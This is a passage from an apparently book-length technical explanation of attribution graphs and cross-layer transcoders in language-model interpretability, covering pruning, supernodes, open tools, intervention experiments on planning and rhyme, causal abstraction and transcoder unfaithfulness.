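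Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and for every later one. Let $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ be the stream at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ the activations of that layer's features and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ the reconstruction of the layer's MLP output. Then

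$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, \mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

A JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The sum in the second equation makes the transcoder cross-layer. A per-layer transcoder would have only the term with $\ell' = \ell$.

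Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together, by minimizing

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\, \|\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output, $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researchers choose. Because tanh rises at first and then levels off at 1, a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features.

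They trained such transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features, and on a small 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million. The largest transcoders averaged 235 active features per token in Haiku and 88 in the small model. On the Copenhagen prompt, the seven-step chain collapsed into features at layer 1. The average path length from the prompt to the output was 2.3, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

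Short paths are easier to follow, and they are less likely to be interrupted by a step the transcoder failed to learn. However, producing them requires many extra decoder weights, and the shortcuts may not exist in the original model.

### From a prompt to a graph

The most direct use of a trained transcoder is to put it into the model. In the replacement model, the transcoder's reconstructions take the place of all the MLP outputs, and attention runs as usual. Errors at early layers change the input to later ones and build up, and even the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt they want to study, and compute the attribution graph from it. The procedure has six steps:

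1. Run the prompt through the original model. Record the residual stream, the attention patterns, the normalization scales and the MLP outputs.
2. Feed the recorded streams to the transcoder and list the features that are active at each position.
3. At every layer and position, subtract the reconstruction from the true MLP output. Add the difference back as a constant.
4. Hold the attention patterns and normalization scales at their recorded values.
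5. Compute an edge into each active feature, and into each likely next token, from everything earlier that can affect it.
6. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.

After the fourth step, every activation and every logit exactly matches the original model's on this prompt. The constants guarantee this match, so it does not show that the transcoder is any good. Even a transcoder with random features would produce an exact match, but the corrections would account for nearly all of the result. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it farther away.

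The graph has four types of nodes:

| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The vector of one token in the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active feature at one position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | The part of one MLP output, at one position, that the transcoder failed to reconstruct | No | Yes |
| Output | The logit of one likely next token | Yes | No |

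The error node represents part of the output of the original model's MLP, which the MLP computes from the same input as the rest. The node has no incoming edges because the transcoder doesn't show how the MLP computes that part. For the output nodes, Hanna and Ameisen take the most likely next tokens until these cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the edge is the source's activation multiplied by a weight that collects all the linear paths between them:

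$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{T}\, J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ represents the part of the original model that connects the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$.

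$J_{\ell}$ is a sum over paths. At each layer along a path, a vector either stays in the residual stream unchanged or goes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's $W_O W_V$ and by the recorded attention weight. No path goes through an MLP, because the transcoder's features replace the MLPs. An influence that passes through another feature counts as two edges. For embedding and error nodes, the token's vector or the error vector replaces the activation and decoder vectors.

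Building the graph doesn't require listing the enormous number of paths, because a single backward pass from the target's encoder vector can compute all of the target's incoming edges. A backward pass is the procedure that computes gradients during training. Hanna and Ameisen report that a whole graph takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

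A feature's incoming edges add up to its preactivation, its total input before the JumpReLU threshold. That threshold is the only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues. Hanna and Ameisen describe the same procedure as removing all the nonlinearities, because they also hold the feature activations fixed while computing edges. Both descriptions give the same edges on the original prompt. The threshold matters once someone changes a feature and wants to know which others turn on or off.

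### One target feature, with invented numbers

Suppose we want to explain why a "say Austin" feature is active at the last word of the Dallas prompt. The features and numbers in this example are invented. The "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 1 and three incoming edges.

A feature for "say a capital" is active at the same position with strength 2. Its decoder vector and the target's encoder vector have a dot product of 0.6, so the edge through the residual stream has a weight of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. With a cross-layer transcoder, the 0.6 could be a sum, such as 0.4 from what the feature writes at its own layer and 0.2 from what it writes at the next.

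A feature for "Texas" is active with strength 1.5 at the position of "Dallas". One attention head gives that position a weight of 0.4. The head's matrices transform the "Texas" feature's decoder vector, and the result has a dot product of 0.5 with the target feature's encoder vector. The edge from the "Texas" feature to the target feature through this head therefore has a weight of 1.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3.

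An error node at an earlier layer contributes another 0.3. The total is

$$1.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.8$$

This is above the threshold of 1, so the JumpReLU passes it on, and "say Austin" is active with strength 1.8.

On a different prompt, the two dot products would still be 0.6 and 0.5, but the activations, the attention weight, the error and the normalization scales (set to 1 in this example) would change.

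Because of the threshold, setting a feature to 0 can lower the target's activation by more than the size of its edge. If we set "Texas" to 0, the total falls to 1.5 and the target's activation falls by 0.3, the size of the edge. If we instead set "say a capital" to 0, the total falls to 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the target turns off and its activation falls by the full 1.8, although the edge was only 1.2. Similarly, if the error had contributed −0.6 instead of 0.3, the total would have been 0.9, also below the threshold, and "say Austin" would have been off even though both features were just as active.

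An attribution graph gives nodes only to active features, so a feature that has been fully suppressed does not appear in it. This can hide an important step. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Haiku in which features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. The model's reply depends on that suppression, but when the suppression succeeds, the "can't answer" features are missing from the graph unless a researcher adds them.

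### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which parts to keep, Ameisen and colleagues compute how much each node influences the output along all routes. They replace every edge with its absolute value, then scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the table of these scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

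where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct edges, $A^2$ covers routes with two steps, and so on.

In the invented example, the scaled edges into "say Austin" are 2/3 from "say a capital", 1/6 from "Texas" and 1/6 from the error. Suppose that "say Austin" provides half of the scaled input to the "Austin" logit, and that a direct edge from "Texas" provides a quarter. The influence of "say a capital" on the logit is then 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and that of "Texas" is 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/3. The two features influence the logit equally, although the edge to "say Austin" from "say a capital" is four times as large as the one from "Texas".

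By default, the procedure keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. For one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, lowering the node threshold from 95% to 80% reduces the graph from 236 nodes to 55.

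Pruning makes a graph readable, but the chosen cutoff excludes some real influences, so a pruned graph cannot show that the later features depend on nothing else. The diagrams in published case studies also omit parts that the researchers consider necessary but boring, such as features for "this is a math problem" in a graph about addition.

### Supernodes

A pruned graph still has too many features that do almost the same thing. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features active at the word "Digital" respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, the only relevant information they carry is that the word starts with D, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues group them into one supernode, which they treat as a single unit. The boxes in their simplified diagrams are supernodes,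 and an arrow between two boxes summarizes many edges.

Ameisen and colleagues form the groups by hand. They tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or their connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. The example suggests that this is because what a group's members have in common depends on the prompt. In a sentence about electronics, the same three features might belong with others for computers, because the word's meaning would matter there rather than its first letter. They generally want a group's members to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction, but they adapt these criteria to the claim they are making.

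Some supernodes group features that are only loosely related. In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one supernode combines a feature for the name "Michael", a feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and features with several unrelated meanings. One feature in this supernode is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a pipeline that groups features automatically by merging those it has given the same name and role. Its groups are more repeatable than hand-made ones but depend on the labels being right. Manual work is still common. For example, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends attribution graphs to models that take images as well as text, relies on human experts to extract the final circuit from the full graph.

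This makes it hard to treat the boxes, or supernodes, as symbols, because closure is informative only if the vocabulary has an independent basis. Single features have one, since training fixes them before anyone looks at the prompt. Supernodes often don't, because researchers choose their member features after seeing the graph, partly for having similar edges. A rule such as "Texas activates say Austin" is therefore better supported when it is about two features than when it is about two supernodes, but most of the rules that people can read in these graphs are about supernodes.

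### What the open tools changed

Anthropic did not release the code that trained its cross-layer transcoders, and outsiders cannot run experiments inside Haiku. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) presented *circuit-tracer*, an open library that computes attribution graphs, displays them and lets users set features to chosen values. It handles models of up to 14 billion parameters and needs only one prompt, whereas earlier open software for finding circuits had reached models of about 2 billion parameters and needed a dataset of prompts and a measure of performance for each task. The website Neuronpedia runs the library for two small models, so people can make graphs without writing code.

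The library requires transcoders that somebody has already trained. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists transcoders for these models:

| Model | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Yes | None listed |
| Gemma-3, 270 million to 27 billion | Yes | None listed |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | None listed | Yes |

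Cross-layer transcoders are rarer because they take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a high-end graphics processor. They estimated more than 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released open code for training transcoders and used it on GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. For the Llama model, they trained 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in total, in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Much of the engineering deals with storing the model's activations, which training reuses many times. Compression reduced them from about 20 terabytes to about 4. CLT-Forge then passes the finished transcoder to circuit-tracer, which computes the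 attribution graphs, again with fixed attention patterns.

These tools produce the same kind of attribution graph, but they let researchers check whether the published graphs depend on one company's models. When Hanna and colleagues gave the Dallas question to the small Gemma-2 model, the graph again contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". They also note that researchers still label features and form supernodes largely by hand, and that nobody knows how to combine the graphs of many prompts into one account of how a model does a task.

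### What one edge claims

In the local replacement model for the Dallas prompt, the edge of 1.2 from "say a capital" to "say Austin" means that 1.2 of the target's preactivation of 1.8 comes directly from that source. If the source were 10% more active, with the attention patterns, the normalization scales and all other nodes held fixed, the preactivation would rise by 0.12. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes the matrix behind such edges as "locally linear propagation of an MLP-output perturbation through the fixed computation graph".

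Within the local replacement model, this causal claim is exact. On another prompt, the fixed weight would still be 0.6, but the same rise in the source might leave "say Austin" below its threshold and so have no effect on anything later. The edge also leaves out any effect that the change in the source would have had on where the model attends.

The edge between the two features passes through the original model's residual stream and attention matrices, but the features at both ends belong to the transcoder. Treating the edge as a step in the original model therefore requires two assumptions. The first is that the original MLP at the source adds the "say a capital" direction in response to what the feature's encoder detects. The second is that the original MLP at the target responds to the incoming vector as the "say Austin" feature does. Calculating the edge tests neither assumption, so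 researchers have to change the feature's direction in the original model and observe the effect.

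## Whether features cause what the graphs say they cause

In an adding machine, setting cell C to 0 changes the answer only if the tens stage uses C. The equivalent experiment on a language model is to change how much of a feature's direction enters the residual stream of the original model, run the remaining layers, and compare the result with what the attribution graph implies.

With a per-layer transcoder, this takes one addition. Hanna and Ameisen change an entry in the list of feature activations, turning $\mathbf{z}$ into $\mathbf{z}'$, and add

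$$\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})$$

to the original MLP's output, where the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the decoder vectors. Setting "Texas" from 1.5 to 0 subtracts 1.5 times its decoder vector. The MLP itself stays in place, so the part of its output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct is still there.

### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, and adding the change at each of them as the model runs can count one effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 2's output may be part of what causes layer 3's. The change at layer 2 then already alters what layer 3's MLP produces, and the researcher would be adding the feature's own change at layer 3 on top of that. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

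1. Run the prompt through the original model and record the MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a new value for the feature and a range of layers.
3. At each layer in the range, add the change in what the feature writes to the recorded MLP output, and hold the output at that value.
4. Let the layers after the range run as usual, except that attention patterns stay at their recorded values.

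MLPs inside the range cannot respond to the intervention because their outputs are already fixed, but their response is often what the researchers want to see. Ending the range early leaves out part of what the feature writes, while extending it over the whole model would prevent every MLP from responding.

The acronym prompt from the previous section, which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", illustrates this. The "Analytics" features affect the answer mostly through features in layers 13 and beyond, such as "say DA_" and "say DAG". Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off as the end of the range approached layer 13, and to shrink once the range extended far enough to fix the outputs of those later layers too. They also describe a variant, iterative patching, that recomputes the features inside the range. It captures knock-on effects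 there, but only as the transcoder computes them, and its errors can cascade.

### Effects that the arithmetic guarantees

Constrained patching guarantees that some of a graph's predictions hold, because it repeats the calculation that produced an edge's weight, using the same decoder vector, attention patterns and encoder vector. In the invented example from the previous section, removing "say a capital" was therefore bound to lower the total input of "say Austin" by 1.2. Such a prediction would hold even for two features with random directions.

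Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this. They call direct effects guaranteed if the range ends at the target's layer, and nearly forced in general when attention is frozen. The experiments can still test longer chains. Suppose A excites B, B excites C, and C makes some word more likely. Inhibiting A lowers the input to B almost by definition. But unless A also has a direct edge to C, C falls only if the original MLP at B's layer then writes less of B's decoder direction, which the transcoder's weights cannot guarantee.

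Lindsey and colleagues accordingly regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Measuring them doesn't require a transcoder.

### From Austin to Sacramento

For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues sorted the features into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital", and settled the groups before measuring any effects. They then inhibited one group at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its original activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.

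The drop in "Texas" is almost guaranteed, so the changes in Haiku's answer are better evidence. Haiku gave the capitals of other states when "Dallas" was inhibited, and completions that weren't capitals when "say a capital" was inhibited. We would expect these mistakes from a model that had lost one half of the question and kept the other.

Few kinds of damage would make a model answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", though many could stop it from answering "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues therefore ran the prompt again with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. When they activated these features on the original prompt and inhibited "Texas", the answer changed to "Sacramento". Some replacements that were not U.S. states needed a stronger intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest this is because such features fit less naturally into this circuit.

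They also conclude that the two-step route operates alongside a shortcut. "Texas" is still a cause, just as C was in the adding machine that used both C and the comparison of digits.

The acronym prompt gave a more mixed result. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each group of features by multiplying it by −1. Suppressing the features for a word lowered the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" lowered "say DA_". But suppressing "say _A", which looks like an essential step in the diagram, barely changed the answer until they multiplied it by −5. They say this is partly because the group contains only one feature, while "say D_" contains six, and partly because it affects the answer only through "say DA_".

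### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues traced a longer chain in a poem. They asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, rather than becoming active only when Haiku reached the end of the line.

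"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tested whether features for possible rhyme words affected the last word of a line of verse. It suppressed those features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when this was done at the line break. This is strong evidence that the features mattered there, because if adding "green" simply made that word more likely, it should have worked at other positions too.

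The features also affected the words before the rhyme. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the added word 70% of the time. The second line of one poem about rain had ended in "enchanting us all", but with "green" added it became "And all the world is wet and green." With "rabbit" added, the same poem ended in "hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

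Adding a feature shows what later layers do when they receive it, but not how often the model produces that feature on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

### Planning in open models

Hanna and Ameisen turned the idea of planning into two criteria and applied them to five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model plans for a word only if it has an internal representation of the word that meets both:

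- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce the word at some point after the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce a context that suits the word.

They do not accept readability as a substitute, and one of their experiments found something close to the idle cell C in a real model. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduces an animal. They trained a probe, a small network that predicts something from activations, to predict from the last token of the prompt which of four animals the model would name. On Llama-3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 at nearly every layer.

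They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the later text depended on what the probe had found, the other animal should have appeared, but it did so in fewer than 10% of cases. The models may also have stored the animal at other positions, but the information at this position had little effect on which animal appeared.

Their main test of planning uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and producing "an" rather than "a" requires the model to already represent the profession. The dataset has 458 such sentences, of which 105 call for "an". The 14-billion-parameter model correctly produced "an" more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest models always produced "a".

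Even some of the weaker models had features for the planned word at the position of "is". When a model had chosen the right article, Hanna and Ameisen set these features to zero, and the probability of that article fell. When a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of the right one rose. Both effects occurred almost only in sentences that needed "an", presumably because "a" is the default. Multiplying the same number of randomly chosen active features did not help.

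These results could still come from a direct effect if the "accountant" feature's decoder vector overlaps with the unembedding vector for "an", so that strengthening the feature raises the logit for "an". To check, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features and repeated the interventions. Setting the planning features to 0 now hurt the answer less, and multiplying them made the answer worse about as often as it made it better. Much of the original effect must therefore have passed through later features, probably including those that promote "a" or "an", as in the graph. The same control would be useful for the Dallas prompt, where the added "California" features might promote "Sacramento" directly.

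The results were similar for the choice between "is" and "are" in sentences about how many animals remain. Small models completed some of these with "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use its result in time to choose the verb. For the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the interventions had little effect, mainly because the models had few planning features active.

The couplet results differ from those for Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the rhyme features at the end of a first line by −3 and added those from another couplet at seven times their original strength. The 14-billion-parameter model ordinarily rhymes about 60% of the time. After the change, it and the 8-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the criterion for forward planning.

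They tested for backward planning by removing the last word from each line a model had written with this steering and from the version it had written without it, then having the steered model finish both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both, so the words leading up to the rhyme had done little to prepare for it. This negative result makes the positive ones more credible because it shows that an intervention can fail to support an appealing explanation of what a model does.

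### A correlation over 20 prompts

Researchers chose which behaviors to study in all of these cases, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues so also ran a more systematic test on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature in each graph in turn, patching from the feature's own layer through two layers later, and measured how much the activation of each later feature changed. They compared these changes with the ablated feature's influence on each later feature in the graph, counting both direct and indirect paths.

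The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly, was 0.72. Relatively few pairs in the plotted examples had a large influence but no effect, or a large effect but little influence.

This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter to which, but weaker evidence that the chains in them are right. The comparison uses absolute values, so a pair would count as agreement even if the graph showed the first feature exciting the second when it actually inhibited it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of layers was arbitrary. Some of the pairs must also be directly connected, so constrained patching alone would produce part of the agreement. A correlation restricted to effects that pass through at least one other feature would be more informative.

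A graph's connections can sometimes predict an effect that a feature's label would not. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, describes two features for "green". One connects to later features for color names in general, and the other to features for the code that computers use for green. Suppressing the second feature should therefore affect the model's answers to questions about the code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed this feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

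### Large pushes, groups and chosen layers

Many of these interventions were unnaturally strong. To change an answer, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to 0 was not enough. When they added features that had been inactive, they often used activations well above the usual ones. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" and replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features at six times their normal strength. The model gave a synonym, but the answer switched only when the strength reached about four times normal.

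Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features play the roles shown in the graphs and that the interventions capture those roles incompletely. For instance, constrained patching changes what a feature writes only up to the end of the chosen range of layers, so the feature's full effect is hard to measure.

This explanation is plausible, but a strong push can also affect other features, because feature directions overlap. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, lowering one feature by 1 changes the input to the other by 0.1. Lowering it by 10 changes that input by 1, which may be enough to switch the other feature on or off. These features are also never negative in an ordinary run, so an experiment with a factor of −5 shows that the model responds to a direction, but not that the feature's normal presence makes a difference. Hanna and Ameisen's ablations avoid this problem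 because they set features to 0, their most common value.

Researchers also tend to change whole supernodes, which are groups of features, rather than single features. Ameisen and colleagues explain that a single feature often seems to contribute only part of one component of the mechanism. If so, changing one feature should have little effect. But an experiment on a group tests the sum of its features' directions, so some of the features could contribute nothing without anybody noticing.

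Experimenters also have to choose the layer where patching ends, and different groups of features act at different depths. In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several end layers and used the one with the largest effect, but the best of several attempts will usually look better than a typical one. The researchers describe the resulting validation as very coarse, since the graphs in principle predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature.

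### When a network implements an algorithm

How much such choices matter depends on what it means for a network to carry out a process that we describe in simpler terms. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal account, in which a causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that determines its value from the values of others. Column addition, with a variable for the carry, could be one causal model, and a network with all its neurons could be another. Roughly, the simple model is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the simple model's variables match interventions on the network that have the same effects.

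A common test is the interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it would have had on a different input. For example, 47 + 38 needs a carry and 42 + 35 doesn't. If we run the addition algorithm on the first sum but use the carry from the second, the answer is 75. In the adding machines, the same swap sets C to 0 during 47 + 38, so machine A outputs 75 as the algorithm does, and machine B doesn't. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the machine and the algorithm give the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test when they put California's features into the Dallas prompt, but they also adjusted the strength of the features.

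Networks rarely store a variable in a place of its own. Geiger and colleagues therefore extend the theory to variables that are spread over overlapping sets of neurons, and they count the features of sparse autoencoders among these. To intervene on such a variable, researchers apply an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, to the network's internal vector $h$. They then exchange some of the resulting numbers between two runs and convert back:

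$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

Nothing in this definition requires $\phi$ to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that four further assumptions hold:

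- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

They consider these assumptions reasonable for real networks. If they are right, passing the test means nothing unless there is some limit on $\phi$.

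Machine B shows how a map can create the causal effect that it seems to discover. Just before the tens stage of 47 + 38, the top tens digit is 4 and C is 1. Let $\phi$ subtract C from the tens digit and leave everything else unchanged, which turns (4, 1) into (3, 1). Replacing the 1 with the 0 from the other sum gives (3, 0). To convert back, we add C to the tens digit, which gives 3 + 0 = 3. The machine now adds 3 and 3, finds by comparing the units digits that it needs a carry, and prints 75. The same method works for every pair of sums (if the tens stage can also accept a 10). Machine B never reads C, but it would pass the test for C perfectly because the map changes the tens digit, which the machine uses.

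Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned in practice. They used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm they tested has one variable, which records the order of the names. When they trained a neural network to serve as $\phi$, interchange intervention accuracy on test sentences reached 100% even for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

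Restricting the map makes the test informative again. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps that rotate or reflect the space, accuracy rose as the largest model learned the task and came close to perfect only once that model was fully trained. This limit also rules out the map used on machine B, although linearity alone would not, since subtracting C is linear. But the restricted test can miss some variables, because a network may store them in ways that no rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, which they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

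Sparse features do fairly well by this standard. Changing a feature moves the vector along a direction already fixed by training that doesn't use the results of any intervention, so the map can't be fitted to make an experiment succeed. Researchers still have a little freedom to shape the result when they choose the members of a group, the strength of the push and the end layer, especially if they choose by the size of the effect. This is far less freedom than Sutter and colleagues gave their neural networks, and it seems unlikely to account for an answer as specific as "Sacramento". It more plausibly explains small effects that appear only at one layer or at a large multiple.

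### Partial causes

Some groups of features meet the causation condition on some prompts. The best evidence is for the planning features in Qwen-3, because simply removing them made the right article less likely, and a control showed that much of the effect passed through later features. The evidence for "Texas" and for the planned rhymes in Haiku is almost as good, but it relies on stronger interventions. Unlike the idle cell in machine B, these features affect the output. Most edges in a typical graph lack such evidence, and few experiments have tested features one at a time.

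The features are also weaker causes than the symbols in column addition. Erasing the carry mark in 47 + 38 changes the answer every time, whereas setting a group of features to 0 often leaves a model's answer unchanged. This is compatible with the causation condition, which doesn't require a symbol to be the only cause of what follows, but something else must then be producing the same answer. If other features are, a description in terms of features could still be complete, but if the cause is activity that the transcoder doesn't capture, the closure condition fails.

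## Whether the mechanism found is the model's own

The interventions described so far change how much of a feature's direction is in the residual stream and measure what later layers do with it. They don't show how the model came to write that direction. A transcoder's encoder suggests an answer, because it responds to some pattern in the MLP's input, but the original MLP may write the same vector in response to something else. Suppose two adding machines both set the carry cell correctly for every sum. One adds the units digits and checks whether the total is at least ten, and the other looks the digits up in a list of the 45 pairs that produce a carry. Changing the cell has the same effect in both machines, so a researcher can't tell from this experiment which one she has.

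A transcoder lacks mechanistic faithfulness if it reaches the right output by a different mechanism from the MLP's. Even if every transcoder trained on a model were unfaithful, the model could still run rules over features, but the attribution graphs would show the transcoders' rules instead of the model's.

### When a good fit can mislead

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, traces the problem to the move from autoencoders to transcoders in 2024. If an autoencoder's features are readable and reconstruct the activations accurately, we can learn from them what the activations contain, even if the computation is still hard to follow in those terms. A transcoder models a computation, so it can have readable features and low error on ordinary text but still compute its output differently from the MLP, much as different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list.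 Olah, who also worked on *Circuit Tracing*, admits that he underestimated how big a change the move to transcoders was.

He thinks the two routes can differ only so far, since a transcoder has to match the true MLP output at every layer using a single nonlinearity. Two sorting programs that had to hold the same list in memory after every step would probably be the same program. But there is still room for them to differ within one layer, and he built a small example to show it. (He asks readers to treat the results as preliminary, like something a colleague presents at a lab meeting.)

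### A feature for one data point

The target in Olah's example is a network that computes the absolute value of each number in its input. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input number is sometimes zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network learns the same two features per number without special help.

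Olah then made one input recur. In 5% of the training examples, the input was a point $p$ with 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that contributes

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, so it switches on for $p$ and writes $p$. The target network has no such feature and treats $p$ like any other input. The transcoder's features for the first three numbers changed as well, so that they no longer responded to $p$.

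This solution is sparser because it uses one active feature at $p$, while the correct mechanism uses three. A simplified example with invented weights and nonnegative inputs shows what can go wrong. Let the ordinary feature for the first number be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$, with matching features for the other two, and let the memorizing feature be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$. If only one number is above zero, its own feature copies it and the other features stay off, so the output is correct. The output is also correct at $p$, where the ordinary features are off and the memorizing feature equals 1, which gives (1, 1, 1). But given (1, 1, 0), the target returns (1, 1, 0) and the transcoder returns (0, 0, 0), because every feature is off. If two of the numbers are rarely active together, this mistake hardly affects the average error.

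Memorizing features form only when a data point is repeated and activity is penalized. Olah found that the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty determined whether they formed. Web text repeats many passages, such as software licenses. A language model memorizes some of these, and a transcoder feature for a memorized passage would be correct. But we can't tell from the transcoder alone whether the model memorized a passage or only the transcoder did.

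### Jacobian matching

At $p$, the target and the transcoder give the same output, but they would respond differently to a small change in the input. The Jacobian is a table of these responses, with one entry for how much each output number changes per unit of change in each input number. In the simplified example, the tables at $p$ for the first three numbers are

$$J_{\text{target}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

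In the target, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, every output depends equally on all three.

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty for the difference between the two tables:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

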